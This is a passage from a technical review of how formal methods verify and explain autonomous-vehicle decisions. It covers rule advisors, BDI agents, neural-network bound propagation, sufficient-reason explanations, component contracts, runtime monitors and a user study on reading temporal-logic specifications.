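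The largest collection does not use time operators. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code and turned those that apply to self-driving cars into 313 short entries in a program called RoTRA. The car sends RoTRA its beliefs and intentions, and RoTRA returns every action that the matching rules call for, labelled "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Code only recommends it. For example, a car that leaves a foggy area with its fog lights on receives "must: fog lights off". One query took about a thousandth of a second.

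These labels help to justify a manoeuvre that breaks a rule. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit ranking in the Code, in which a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. Suppose cones and a temporary sign close the left lane. Moving right breaks the everyday rule to keep left, but staying in the left lane breaks the temporary closure, which ranks higher. The car can therefore justify moving right by naming both the rule it obeyed and the lesser rule it broke. RoTRA does not yet contain this ranking or check whether its answers conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) also lists a way to handle "broken" rules as still to be developed.

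### Words that resist formalisation

Junction rules are among the easiest road rules to formalise. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) points out that most other rules describe how a good driver behaves instead of stating clear duties or prohibitions. The UK's Law Commission, whose review Alves and colleagues cite, considered it neither desirable nor realistic to make developers prescribe a car's behaviour for every situation.

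"Safe distance" looks like a matter of arithmetic. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed v. The car behind reacts after t seconds and brakes at rate a, while the car ahead brakes at rate b. To avoid a collision, the car behind needs a gap of at least:

vt + v²/2a − v²/2b

If two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the driver behind takes half a second to react, and both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the following car needs a gap of 12.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be 25.5 metres. If the car ahead hits something and stops dead, it must be 64.6 metres. The formula is exact, but engineers have to choose which of these events a "safe" gap must allow for, and their choice affects both safety and how much traffic a road can carry.

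The junction agent treats "safe gap" as a single yes-or-no belief, which the simulation sets at random. This is enough to check the agent's logic, but on a real road the perception system would have to decide how large a gap is safe, and that decision would be harder to see there than in the rule. The same is true of RoTRA's "visibility seriously reduced".

Some words don't even suggest a measurement. British law requires drivers to be considerate to other road users, so RoTRA includes consideration among the actions it returns, but Collenette and colleagues don't try to define it. They tested a simulated car programmed to follow every "must" rule and ignore every "should" rule. It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers judged that it would fail a driving test. Being considerate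 was one of its "musts", but the car broke that rule because the word was never defined. Making it follow the "should" rules as well fixed its behaviour in these tests, so detailed advice can partly replace a definition.

### When the belief is false

The main objection to BDI agents in cars is that their beliefs usually come from a neural network. AJPF proved only that the junction agent never enters while it has a road user recorded in its way, so the proof does not cover road users that the car fails to detect. Suppose a car reaches 10,000 junctions where a person is crossing, and its perception misses the person at ten of them. The agent may drive into the junction all ten times without violating the proven property, and each time its log will record that it entered because the road was clear.

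In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Uber's software tracked the woman but predicted too late that she would be in the car's way. A BDI agent that took its beliefs from that software would have had no reason to brake earlier, however carefully someone had verified the agent.

Dennis and colleagues accept this limit. Their guarantee concerns the vehicle's decisions, and they argue that it is most important to establish that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. People judge human drivers similarly, treating someone who failed to see a pedestrian differently from someone who saw the pedestrian and drove on.

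Collenette and colleagues could tell from their cars' recorded beliefs whether a violation came from a false belief or an ignored rule. Waymo's recall report on closed freeway lanes left open whether the cause was poor recognition or wrong priorities. A record of beliefs and plans would have shown the cause in each car, and so whether to retrain the perception system or change a priority.

Programmers can also make the agent more cautious about what it doesn't know. An agent with no information would satisfy the property about entering, because it would have recorded no road user. Alves and colleagues therefore also checked a stricter property, under which the agent enters only if it has recorded both that there is a safe gap and that there is no road user. Luckcuck suggests adding protection in the design around the agent, such as checks that stop one component's error from spreading. A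 plan might require the camera and the lidar to agree that the road is clear, though this helps less when fog or heavy rain affects both.

These replies are convincing about responsibility but much less so about safety. Decision programs that can be read and checked make it easier to find out what went wrong, and they rule out failures in which the car has the right information but makes a bad choice. They don't explain why the network reported an empty road. Explaining that requires other methods, including proofs about the network itself.

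The approach also requires someone to write a plan for every kind of decision, including awkward ones such as whether to drive around a puddle. The same difficulty led companies to give up written rules. An agent's reasons can also be easy to read partly because its world is simple.

No car in commercial service is known to make its decisions this way. Tesla and Waymo rely on learned components to generate the car's path. The platoon agent has controlled simulated cars and small outdoor rovers, while the taxi, the junction agent and RoTRA have run only in grid simulations.

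RoTRA might be the easiest to adopt, because it can advise or monitor a car without access to the maker's code. It needs only the car's beliefs and intentions, and Waymo's readable list of objects could supply some of these. An end-to-end network that outputs only a path provides neither. RoTRA also depends on the car to report its beliefs and intentions truthfully, and Collenette and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

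## What can be proved about a driving network

Engineers can also prove things about the neural network that supplies a decision program's beliefs. Because they know the network's weights, they can calculate what it could output for a whole set of images, including images that no camera has recorded.

### Pushing a range through a network

The main technique is bound propagation, and a network with two neurons is enough to show how it works:

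y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the step in each neuron that turns a negative total into zero. Suppose x is the brightness of one pixel, which can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and y is a steering command that keeps the car in its lane if y is at most 0.75. Testing x at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gives y values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. These are all within the limit, but the tests don't cover the infinitely many brightness values in between.

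Interval arithmetic covers all the possible inputs by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the first neuron outputs between 0 and 0.2. The second outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the lower ends and then the upper ends gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for y. The output can't leave that range, but 0.8 is above the limit, so the calculation doesn't show whether the network is safe.

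The true range is 0.5 to 0.6. The calculation gives a wider range because it adds the first neuron's highest output, at x = 0.6, to the second neuron's highest output, at x = 0.4. Splitting the input range at 0.5 removes part of this error.

| x | First neuron | Second neuron | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

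Together, the two halves give a range of 0.4 to 0.7. This is below 0.75, so the limit holds for every brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. The network was just as safe before the split, but the calculation was too coarse to show it. A bound can be too wide but never too narrow, so a successful proof is reliable. A failed proof may mean that the network is unsafe or that the calculation needs smaller pieces.

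A better method, CROWN, keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. The first neuron's total, z = 2x − 1, runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and over that range ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1, which equals x − 0.4. The second neuron's output is exactly 1 − x. Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.6, the true maximum, without any splitting. The bound is rarely exact for large networks, because each straight line adds a small error and the errors build up from layer to layer.

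### Fog, night and low sun on two simulated roads

Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN on networks that steer a simulated car with one front camera. The car drove on a motorway loop and an urban main road, and a separate controller kept it at 20 mph. For each road, a large network first learned to drive, and two smaller ones then learned to imitate it. One trained only in clear conditions, and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun.

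The researchers verified only the smaller networks. These had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons for the motorway, and 50,944 and 101,888 for the main road, where the car needed larger images to stay in its lane. They made the networks wider instead of deeper because deeper networks with the same number of neurons had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

To describe fog mathematically, they rendered the same view twice, once clear and once foggy, and blended the two:

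image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s from 0 to 1

A pixel with a brightness of 0.3 in the clear image and 0.7 in the foggy one has a brightness of 0.5 at s = 0.5. Thousands of pixel values now depend on the single number s, so the problem resembles the example with x. The researchers split the range of s into 16 pieces at each point on the road. With only four pieces, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the allowed limit.

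They derived that limit from the width of the lane. The car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side. A small steering error δ, held for T seconds at speed v, moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by

v²T²δ ÷ 2L

With v = 8.94 metres per second, T = 1.85 seconds and L = 3.005 metres, a steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. The network's steering scale goes up to 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84 ÷ 70 = 0.0120. Because the formula squares v, the tolerance at 60 mph, a more usual motorway speed, would be less than a tenth of a degree.

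At 133 points on the main road, the verifier calculated how far the fog could move the network's steering from its steering on the clear image. The researchers averaged these shifts over the lap and issued a certificate if the average could not exceed the tolerance. The certificate is a mathematical result and does not approve a car for the road. They then compared the certificates with laps driven in the simulator.

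| Training | Condition on the main road | Laps | Furthest from lane centre | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | – | No |
| Clear only | Night | Left the lane | – | No |
| Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | – | No |
| All four conditions | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.59 m | No |
| All four conditions | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.30 m | No |
| All four conditions | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.67 m | Yes |

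The certificates matched the laps in all six comparable cases on the motorway, but Ghalan and colleagues had chosen T by looking at when cars began to leave their lane on that road. The main road is the fairer test because they reused the same value there, and the certificates matched the laps in four of six cases.

### Failures between the test images

The network that had trained only in clear conditions had an average steering error of 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog on the main road, and 0.37 in full low sun. An engineer who checked only the clear and full-strength images would have issued both certificates. But the calculation over the whole range of strengths showed that the error rose to 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41, and to 1.87 times at a low-sun strength of 0.60.

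Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate peaks explain why the car left its lane, but that can't be right as it stands, because the car drove its laps at full strength, where the average error was within the tolerance. More likely, the average hid a few large errors. An error of five times the tolerance at two neighbouring points, or about three seconds of driving, would push the car out of its lane but add only about 0.08 times the tolerance (10 ÷ 133) to the average. The car may also have drifted to positions whose images were not among the 133. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so the failures there remain predictions.

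The researchers first judged each network by its single worst point, but this test rejected networks that drove cleanly. Averaging over a few seconds at a time might be a better compromise, since the tolerance comes from an error that lasts 1.85 seconds.

Averaging also helps explain the odd result in the last row of the table. The only combination of network and condition that earned a certificate on the main road came closest to the edge of the lane without leaving it. The certificate limits how much low sun adds to the steering on average, but not how far the car strays at its worst moment.

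The opposite problem occurred with the two networks that drove cleanly but were not certified. When fog or night was held at a single strength, the average error stayed within the tolerance, whatever the strength. But the verification also covers sequences in which the strength differs at each of the 133 points, and the worst of these produced errors of 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night. A finer calculation would not have helped, because the network does steer that badly on those sequences of images.

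How much this matters depends on the condition. Fog often lies in patches, and a car can pass from clear air into a thick bank within a few metres, so the missing certificate for fog is a reasonable warning. The missing certificate for night is mostly a result of letting daylight turn into night and back between points 14 metres apart, which doesn't happen on a real road.

Ten possible strengths at each of the 133 points would give 10¹³³ combinations, more than anyone could ever drive. The calculation covers them all in a few minutes because the result is an average, so the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each point. Finding it takes 133 × 16, or 2,128, small calculations.

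### Inputs that guarantee a decision

To get closer to a reason than a certificate can, researchers look for inputs that are enough to guarantee the decision. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, call a set of inputs sufficient if holding them at their present values guarantees the same decision while the other inputs vary. If leaving out any one member breaks the guarantee, the set is minimal and is called a sufficient reason.

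Suppose a car follows the rule "brake if the light is red, or if there is an obstacle and it is close":

brake = red ∨ (obstacle ∧ close)

The symbol ∨ means "or". At the moment all three statements are true, and the car brakes.

| Held true | Free to vary | Is braking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Obstacle, close | Yes |
| Obstacle, close | Red | Yes |
| Obstacle | Red, close | No |
| Close | Red, obstacle | No |
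| Red, obstacle | Close | Yes, but "red" is enough by itself |

Braking has two sufficient reasons here, {red} and {obstacle, close}. Each can be correctly proved sufficient, but neither proof shows which reason made the car brake. If the program checks the light first and brakes at once, the red light was the cause and the program never checked for an obstacle. A log would record this order, but the proofs can't show it because they depend only on which outputs go with which inputs.

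A counterfactual test that changes one thing at a time also fails when a car has both a red light and an obstacle to brake for. The car still brakes for the obstacle if the light turns green, and for the light if someone removes the obstacle. Testing them separately would suggest that neither matters, so an investigator would have to change both to find out that they do.

Listing every sufficient reason would be more informative, but the list can be long. If any three of six detections are enough to stop the car and all six are present, there are 20 sufficient reasons. The usual search therefore finds only one. It holds every input fixed, then frees them one at a time, fixing an input again if the decision is no longer guaranteed without it. The search ends with {obstacle, close} if it frees "red" first, and with {red} if it frees "obstacle" first. A passenger could therefore get a different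 explanation of the same stop depending on the order of the search.

For a neural network, bound propagation can check each step. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network with three inputs and two possible answers. When they hold two inputs fixed and let the third vary from 0 to 1, the winning answer scores between 46 and 55 and the other between 15 and 22. The ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are enough to guarantee the winning answer.

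### VeriX: the pixels that have to stay the same

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this kind of search to images, including traffic signs. It lets each free pixel change only by a small amount, ε, because a guarantee for all possible pixel values would have to cover images that no camera could produce. VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those that seem to affect the result least. If a verifier proves that freeing a pixel can't change the network's answer, the pixel counts as irrelevant. Otherwise the pixel becomes part of the explanation, and VeriX usually also produces an altered image that changes the answer.

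For German traffic signs, the average explanation contained 357 pixels and took 854 seconds to compute. Most of these pixels lay on the sign itself, for instance on the arrow of a "keep right" sign. For signs with irregular dark figures, such as the one for roadworks, the explanation included the white background around the figure, which makes sense because a dark patch there might have turned the figure into a different one.

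But these explanations prove less than they seem to. For the traffic signs, ε was 0.5% of the brightness range, or little more than one step on the usual scale of 256. When VeriX marks pixels as irrelevant, it has therefore shown only that changing them by too little for a person to see would not alter the network's answer. The explanation also depends heavily on ε. For one handwritten digit, an ε of 1% left no pixels in the explanation, because no combination of changes that small could alter the answer.

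Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that selects patches of an image by sampling, without proving anything about them. Anchors explained one "keep right" prediction with a patch of the sign, but when the researchers replaced the rest of the image, the network classified it as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence. Only 15 of 100 Anchors explanations for traffic signs remained valid when tested with 1,000 replacement backgrounds each. The paper lists VeriX as 100% robust, but only to changes of up to ε, which doesn't show that its explanations would remain valid with a new background.

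A pixel can also end up in the explanation because the verifier was too weak to prove it irrelevant. When Wu and colleagues used plain bound propagation instead of a more thorough verifier, the average explanation of a handwritten digit grew from 181 pixels to 331. The network was the same, so the extra 150 pixels were due to the weaker verifier rather than to how the network recognises digits. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes a successor, VeriX+, that produces smaller explanations in less time.

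### ViTaX: "even if these pixels change"

Some mistakes are more dangerous than others. If a network confuses a stop sign with a "no passing" sign, the car may still be going slowly enough to avoid harm, but confusing it with a 60 km/h sign could be fatal. A VeriX explanation has to rule out every other label at once, so the most easily confused sign tends to determine the explanation, even if that confusion would be harmless. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduced ViTaX, a method in which the user names the dangerous alternative.

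ViTaX ranks the pixel values by how strongly they affect the score for "60 km/h". It then looks for the longest list, starting from the top of the ranking, for which this holds:

lowest possible score for "stop" > highest possible score for "60 km/h"

The scores cover every way of changing the listed values by up to ε while the rest of the image stays the same. The result is a guarantee such as "even if these pixels change by up to ε, the network still scores 'stop' above '60 km/h'". ViTaX finds the length of the list by repeated halving, so it needs about ten checks for 1,000 values, whereas VeriX needs one per value.

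When Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the same traffic-sign network, ViTaX was 33 times as fast and its lists were much shorter.

| | VeriX | ViTaX |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of values listed | 765 | 31 |
| Average time | 1,536 s | 47 s |
| Values that may change | Those not listed | Those listed |
| Labels ruled out | All others | The one the user names |

The researchers present the shorter lists as an advantage because these focus attention on a small part of the sign. When comparing a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right", for example, ViTaX highlights the side of the arrow where the "turn right" arrowhead would be. This is easy to understand and useful to an engineer.

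But the lengths of the two methods' lists aren't comparable. VeriX lists the pixels that have to stay the same, while ViTaX lists the values that can change with the answer still guaranteed by the verifier. A more robust network would therefore give a longer ViTaX list. A less precise verifier gives a shorter one, so judging by length alone would make the weaker proof look like the better explanation. On a small network for handwritten digits, the list averaged 130 values with an exact method and 111 with an approximate one.

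The guarantee is also narrow. It doesn't stop the network from choosing some third label, and it no longer applies if a pixel outside the list changes. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues kept the listed values fixed and replaced the rest with values from images of the dangerous alternative. The network avoided the dangerous label in 70% of trials with ViTaX's lists and 93% with VeriX's. For larger networks, they used a verifier from a paper on probabilistic analysis, so those results are probably not strict proofs.

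### Networks much smaller than those in cars

An annual competition shows how large a network the best tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on thousands of problems. In one set, the tools had to prove or disprove that a network would label a traffic sign the same way after small changes in brightness. The three networks had between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. No tool proved this in any of the 45 cases, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, disproved it in 36 by finding an altered image that the network labelled wrongly.

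The failures were due more to the networks than to the tools, because a false property can't be proved. Two of the three networks had labelled more than 95% of German test signs correctly, so ordinary testing had given little hint of the problem. Engineers can also examine each altered image and use it in training, which makes a failed property more useful than a disappointing test score.

How hard it is to prove something about a network depends on its size, but also on how much of the image may vary and in what way. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Ghalan and colleagues made verification easier by reducing fog to one number.

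Driving VLAs are also built on transformers, the design behind large language models, and transformers are hard to verify because they multiply their internal values together. The competition's two image transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Alpamayo 1.5 and Tesla's current driving network each have more than 130,000 times as many parameters.

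Explanations take more computation than single proofs. Finding a sufficient reason normally takes one check for each input value, and Bassan and colleagues note that each check is an NP-complete problem, a type for which no fast general method is known. At one second per check, the 39,600 values in a PilotNet image would take 11 hours. Their method merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, designed so that any sufficient reason for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. This saves time, but not enough to explain a decision while the car is driving.

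The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample from eight of the 13, including one from α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. That may be an advance or a bug, and it's impossible to tell which from these problems because their designers had removed most of the properties they could show to be false. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had no incorrect answers.

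The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Even then, many proofs will assume exact arithmetic. The processor in a car rounds its results, so a case very close to the limit could have a different outcome on the road.

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network to find the centre of a Lego road for a small robot car. It had only 234,136 parameters, and its images were 112 pixels wide. Two verifiers could not process the network, one stopped with an error and one gave no answer. Another calculated that, if each pixel changed by 0.1%, the network could place the centre of the road anywhere from pixel 9 to pixel 107. With changes of 1%, the range covered the entire image. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive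 to small changes, but the ranges would also be this wide if the verifier's bounds were very loose.

### Weather, pedestrians and other things without a formula

A proof about fog applies to real fog only as far as its mathematical description of fog is accurate. Suppose full-strength fog lets through 90% of the light from a nearby car and 10% from a distant one. In real fog of half that density, the shares would be the square roots, about 95% and 32%. In a half-and-half blend of the clear and foggy images, they are 95% and 55%, so the distant car is much easier to see than it would be in real fog. The strength of 0.41 that caused trouble for the steering network therefore doesn't match any real density of fog.

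The blend has a similar problem with low sun. It darkens the whole road evenly, whereas a sun at an intermediate height would leave the edge of a shadow across it. An engineer would want to test that edge in case the network has learned to brake for dark shapes.

Some conditions didn't fit the method. Ghalan and colleagues gave up on rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, so two fixed images can't represent it. They also tried real photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, but these came from separate drives, so they differed in camera position as well as weather.

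Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a second network to learn how driving images vary. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The verifier then checks a range of these numbers instead of a range of pixel values. This allows more natural variation than blending two images, but the proof covers only images that the second network can generate. For example, it doesn't cover scenes with a person in a wheelchair if the second network never learned to generate one.

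None of these methods can prove the most important property, that the car brakes for every pedestrian. A proof would require a mathematical definition of the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, which is why engineers use neural networks to recognise pedestrians. Bukhari and colleagues similarly conclude that verification in general covers, in practice, small changes to images that engineers already have and offers no real guarantee for new ones.

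### Proofs about concepts instead of pixels

A list of 357 pixels can be a correct sufficient reason and still be of little use to someone who wants to know why the car stopped. The pixels may cover the whole sign, leaving the person to guess what about them mattered. The proof also can't connect the pixels to a traffic rule, because rules are about signs and lanes.

Sufficient reasons would be easier to read if the inputs were concepts, as in CW-Net, the planner that scores each possible path from a few named numbers. In the earlier example, driving on scored 2 × 0.9 for making progress minus 5 × 0.7 for approaching a stopped vehicle, or −1.7, and stopping scored −0.5. Suppose the score for stopping stays at −0.5. If the stopped-vehicle number stays at 0.7 while progress varies from 0 to 1, driving on scores at most 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, so the car always stops. If progress stays at 0.9 and the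 stopped-vehicle number falls to zero, driving on scores 1.8 and the car doesn't stop. This short calculation proves that "approaching a stopped vehicle" is the only sufficient reason.

This reason is short, and a passenger could understand it. But the proof starts from the number 0.7 and can't show that a stopped vehicle produced that number. On Motional's test track, the proof would have given the same reason for a stop on an empty road.

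## Checking the whole vehicle, and whether people can use the result

Proving something about a driving network or a decision program requires the network's weights or the program's code. Carmakers often have neither, because they buy parts from suppliers that keep their software secret, but they still have to show that the parts work together.

Burgio and colleagues describe this problem using a Citroën Mehari that they fitted out for research in Modena, Italy. Cameras inside the car monitor the driver for drowsiness and distraction, and others monitor the road. Cameras on poles in a test district track pedestrians and cyclists and send the data to the car over the mobile network. A central computer combines all this data and decides whether to warn the driver, brake or make another manoeuvre. The researchers wrote the driver-monitoring software themselves and can inspect every step. In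 a commercial car, they expect that only the supplier could inspect most modules.

### Contracts between parts

They propose assume-guarantee reasoning. For each part, the supplier states an assumption, which is what the part needs in order to work, and a guarantee, which is what the part then does. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, call the pair a contract. In logic, it reads:

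assumption → guarantee

A part therefore breaks its contract only when its assumption is true and its guarantee is false.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), its top speed in this example, and a person is standing in its lane 40 metres ahead. Three suppliers have provided these contracts:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Distance the car covers meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
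| Camera and its network | Daylight, clean lens | Reports anyone in the lane up to 40 m ahead within 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| Planner | Reports arrive within 0.3 s | Sends a brake command within 0.2 s of a report | 3 m |
| Brakes | Dry road | Slow the car at 6 m/s² from 0.3 s after the command | 4.5 m |

Once the brakes are fully on, the car needs another 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. The total is 30.75 metres, so the car stops with 9.25 metres to spare.

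An engineer also has to check that the contracts fit together. The planner's assumption follows from the camera's guarantee, so it needs no further support. No part guarantees daylight, a clean lens or a dry road, so these become assumptions about the whole car. The engineer can then conclude, without examining the inside of the camera's network, that under those three conditions the car stops for anyone standing in its lane 40 metres ahead. If the maker later buys a different camera with the same contract, the rest of the argument still holds.

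Suppose it rains, and on the wet road the brakes can slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared. Braking takes 37.5 metres, and the total stopping distance rises to 49.5 metres. The car hits the person at about 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h), even though every part has met its contract, because the brake supplier guaranteed nothing about wet roads. On a merely damp road that allowed 5 metres per second squared, the car would stop after 34.5 metres, before reaching the person. But nobody could have shown this from the contracts, because a conclusion that rests on a false assumption is unsupported even when it is true.

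Engineers can easily overlook even a plain assumption, such as that the road is dry, and other assumptions are harder to notice. Waymo's older features for not holding up buses worked until a software release changed the predictions they relied on. A written contract between these features and the prediction software might have exposed the conflict before the release, but only if someone had realised that the features depended on any assumptions about the predictions.

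The camera's guarantee is the weakest point in the example. Nobody can prove that a network detects every person, so an honest supplier could offer only a measured rate, such as 99 people in 100. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) discuss the requirement "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". This requirement involves sensor signals, a decision and a physical movement, each of which needs its own kind of specification. They consider it feasible to verify one of these alone but much harder to connect them.

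### Adding up parts that are sometimes wrong

One open challenge that Burgio and colleagues identify is working out the accuracy of the whole system from the accuracy of its parts. The parts' accuracy isn't enough, because the result also depends on whether they fail together. Suppose the car's camera and a camera on a pole each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 10,000. But if fog causes all the misses and blinds both cameras at once, both will miss the same 1 pedestrian in 100, so the second camera adds nothing.

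Burgio and colleagues suggest running software on several processor cores and comparing the results, so that one failed core can't make the car act on a wrong result. If three copies each fail independently 1 time in 100, a majority vote will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But three copies of one network that receive the same image will all make the same learned mistake, so voting among them protects against broken hardware but not against bad weights.

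### Checking the contracts on the road

Because suppliers can't prove guarantees like the camera's, Burgio and colleagues want to check them with runtime verification. A small program called a monitor receives the messages that pass between the parts and compares them with the contracts while the car drives. The monitor can use signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to temporal logic. The brake guarantee becomes:

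□ ( command → ◇[0, 0.3] (deceleration ≥ 6) )

The diamond with its interval means "at some moment in the next 0.3 seconds". STL can also express how badly the car missed a requirement. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) calls this measure robustness. Here, robustness is the strongest deceleration within the 0.3 seconds, minus 6. On the wet road, it would be 3 − 6 = −3.

Suppose the log of the wet-road crash shows a report at 0.30 seconds, a brake command at 0.45 and a deceleration of only 3 at 0.75. The planner took 0.15 seconds, which is within its limit. The monitor raises an alarm about the brakes at 0.75 seconds, although nothing is wrong with them. To identify the real problem, the monitor would also have to check the assumption, for instance with a sensor that detects water on the road.

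Checking the camera is harder. If the network misses someone completely, there is no message to check, so the monitor needs separate evidence, such as lidar data. If the network first reports a person at 22 metres, the report may be 18 metres late, or the person may have just stepped out from behind a van, in which case the camera met its contract.

Uncertain outputs are also hard to check. Burgio and colleagues describe a component that predicts, with some level of confidence, that the driver will fall asleep in five minutes. Suppose the confidence is 70% and the driver is still awake ten minutes later. The prediction allowed for that possibility, so this one case doesn't show that the component is faulty. If only 40 out of 100 such predictions come true, the component is almost certainly unreliable, but there is no single moment when it failed. The car may also have caused some of the misses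 by sounding a warning that woke the driver up. Burgio and colleagues conclude that ordinary runtime verification is not enough and point to versions that handle uncertainty. All this was still a proposal in their 2024 paper, and they had yet to apply it to the Mehari.

A monitor also has to avoid false alarms, which Fremont and colleagues count among the main obstacles. If it makes ten checks a second and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the car gets one about every 17 minutes. Waiting for three bad checks in a row would remove many of these, but it would delay a real alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which time the car in the example travels 3 metres.

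Engineers can also look for broken guarantees before the car is on the road. Fremont and colleagues modeled a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing, and varied the delay, the distance walked and the length of the hesitation. They ran more than 1,000 simulated tests of a real driving system and found several dozen safety violations. When they repeated selected tests on a track with a car and a robotic dummy, they got several unsafe runs and one collision. This method requires no access to the network's weights, and it gives engineers specific failures to replay. But the car's paths on the track differed significantly from the simulated ones, so simulations with no violations would have been less convincing than the failures were.

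### What an alarm explains

From an alarm, an engineer learns which guarantee failed, when, and perhaps by how much. That is often enough to decide which supplier to call and which second of the recording to replay. If the network missed a person, though, the alarm doesn't show whether the cause was a dark coat, a low sun or a gap in the training data. Finding the cause takes counterfactual tests or evidence from inside the network, and the supplier may have to do that work.

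The alarm also doesn't determine what the car should do next. Leahy and colleagues imagine a monitor that detects weakening brakes. The car could then brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions, and somebody has to specify and verify that choice separately. Fremont and colleagues suggest a simpler backup controller, or a human supervisor who can intervene. They accept that a backup controller may have to break a minor rule to satisfy a critical one, for example by parking where parking is forbidden. If the car stopped in such a place, a passenger could at least be told accurately that a monitor raised an alarm and the backup controller took over.

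### Whether people can read a specification

Burgio and colleagues list hard-to-interpret results among the practical limits of formal methods. A tool may report a violation without suggesting a fix, so the engineering team needs an expert to resolve it. Someone also has to read the specification and judge whether it describes safe driving.

Researchers often assume that people can do this. For example, *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes signal temporal logic (STL) as suitable for interpretable models, partly because its expressions are easy to convert into natural language. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, collected 25 papers that made similar claims about temporal logic and found that none had tested the claims on anyone but its own authors.

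They then ran a test with 62 people, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. Participants saw a grid and an STL specification for a blue team's movements. The blue team had to capture a flag and bring it home without running into motionless red players. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

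Suppose a specification requires a car never to exceed 5 metres per second and to be past a crossing within 10 seconds. If the crossing is 60 metres away, no plan can meet the specification, because the car can cover at most 50 metres in that time. If the crossing is 30 metres away, the car can wait for a pedestrian and still get past in time. But the specification is unsafe, because it also allows the car to drive into the pedestrian at 5 metres per second. A reader who checks only the plan in which the car waits will miss this and approve the specification.

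Participants answered 13.6 of 30 cases correctly on average, or 45%. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would score about 50% on average. People did much better on valid specifications than on those that allowed the blue team to lose, where they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for a single winning plan instead of considering every possible plan. Wrongly judging a specification valid is an especially serious error in a safety check, because it lets a dangerous specification through.

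Neither translating the formulas into English nor showing them as decision trees significantly improved accuracy, although people tended to prefer the English version. People more familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

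Familiar words can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues cite Vinter, who found that even trained computer scientists fell back on informal reasoning when a specification referred to real things. Someone who reads "safe gap" in a junction rule may likewise rely on their own idea of safety instead of checking what the program tests.

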